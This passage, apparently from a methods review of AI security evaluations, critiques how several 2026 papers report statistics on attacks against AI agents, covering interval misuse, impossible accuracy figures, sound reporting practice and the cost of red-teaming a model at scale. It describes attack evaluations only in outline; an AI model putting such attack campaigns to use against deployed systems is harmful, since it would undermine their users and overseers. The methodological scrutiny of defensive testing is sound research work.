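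*OTora* (2026) also uses bootstrap intervals, to check whether an attack changes an agent's accuracy on its ordinary tasks. It treats overlapping intervals as confirmation that accuracy is unchanged. With 50 tasks per setting, accuracies of 92% before the attack and 94% during it give a 95% Wald interval of −8 to 12 percentage points for the change, so accuracy could still have fallen substantially. Most of the reported accuracies are also impossible with 50 tasks each scored right or wrong. An accuracy of 93%, for example, would require 46.5 correct answers.

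*PACE* (2026) has one of the more careful reporting plans. It gives the count and a Wilson interval for its main adaptive test, and resamples whole tasks when several attacks share a task. It doesn't pool success rates from benchmarks that define success differently, and it reports technical failures separately so that a crashed run doesn't count as a successful defence.

Cost partly explains why samples remain small, but it doesn't always rule out larger ones. *SIR* reports a cost of about 250 dollars for attacking Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 cases, or five dollars per case. At that price, the 299 independent failed attacks needed to support an upper limit of 1% on the success rate would cost about 1,500 dollars.
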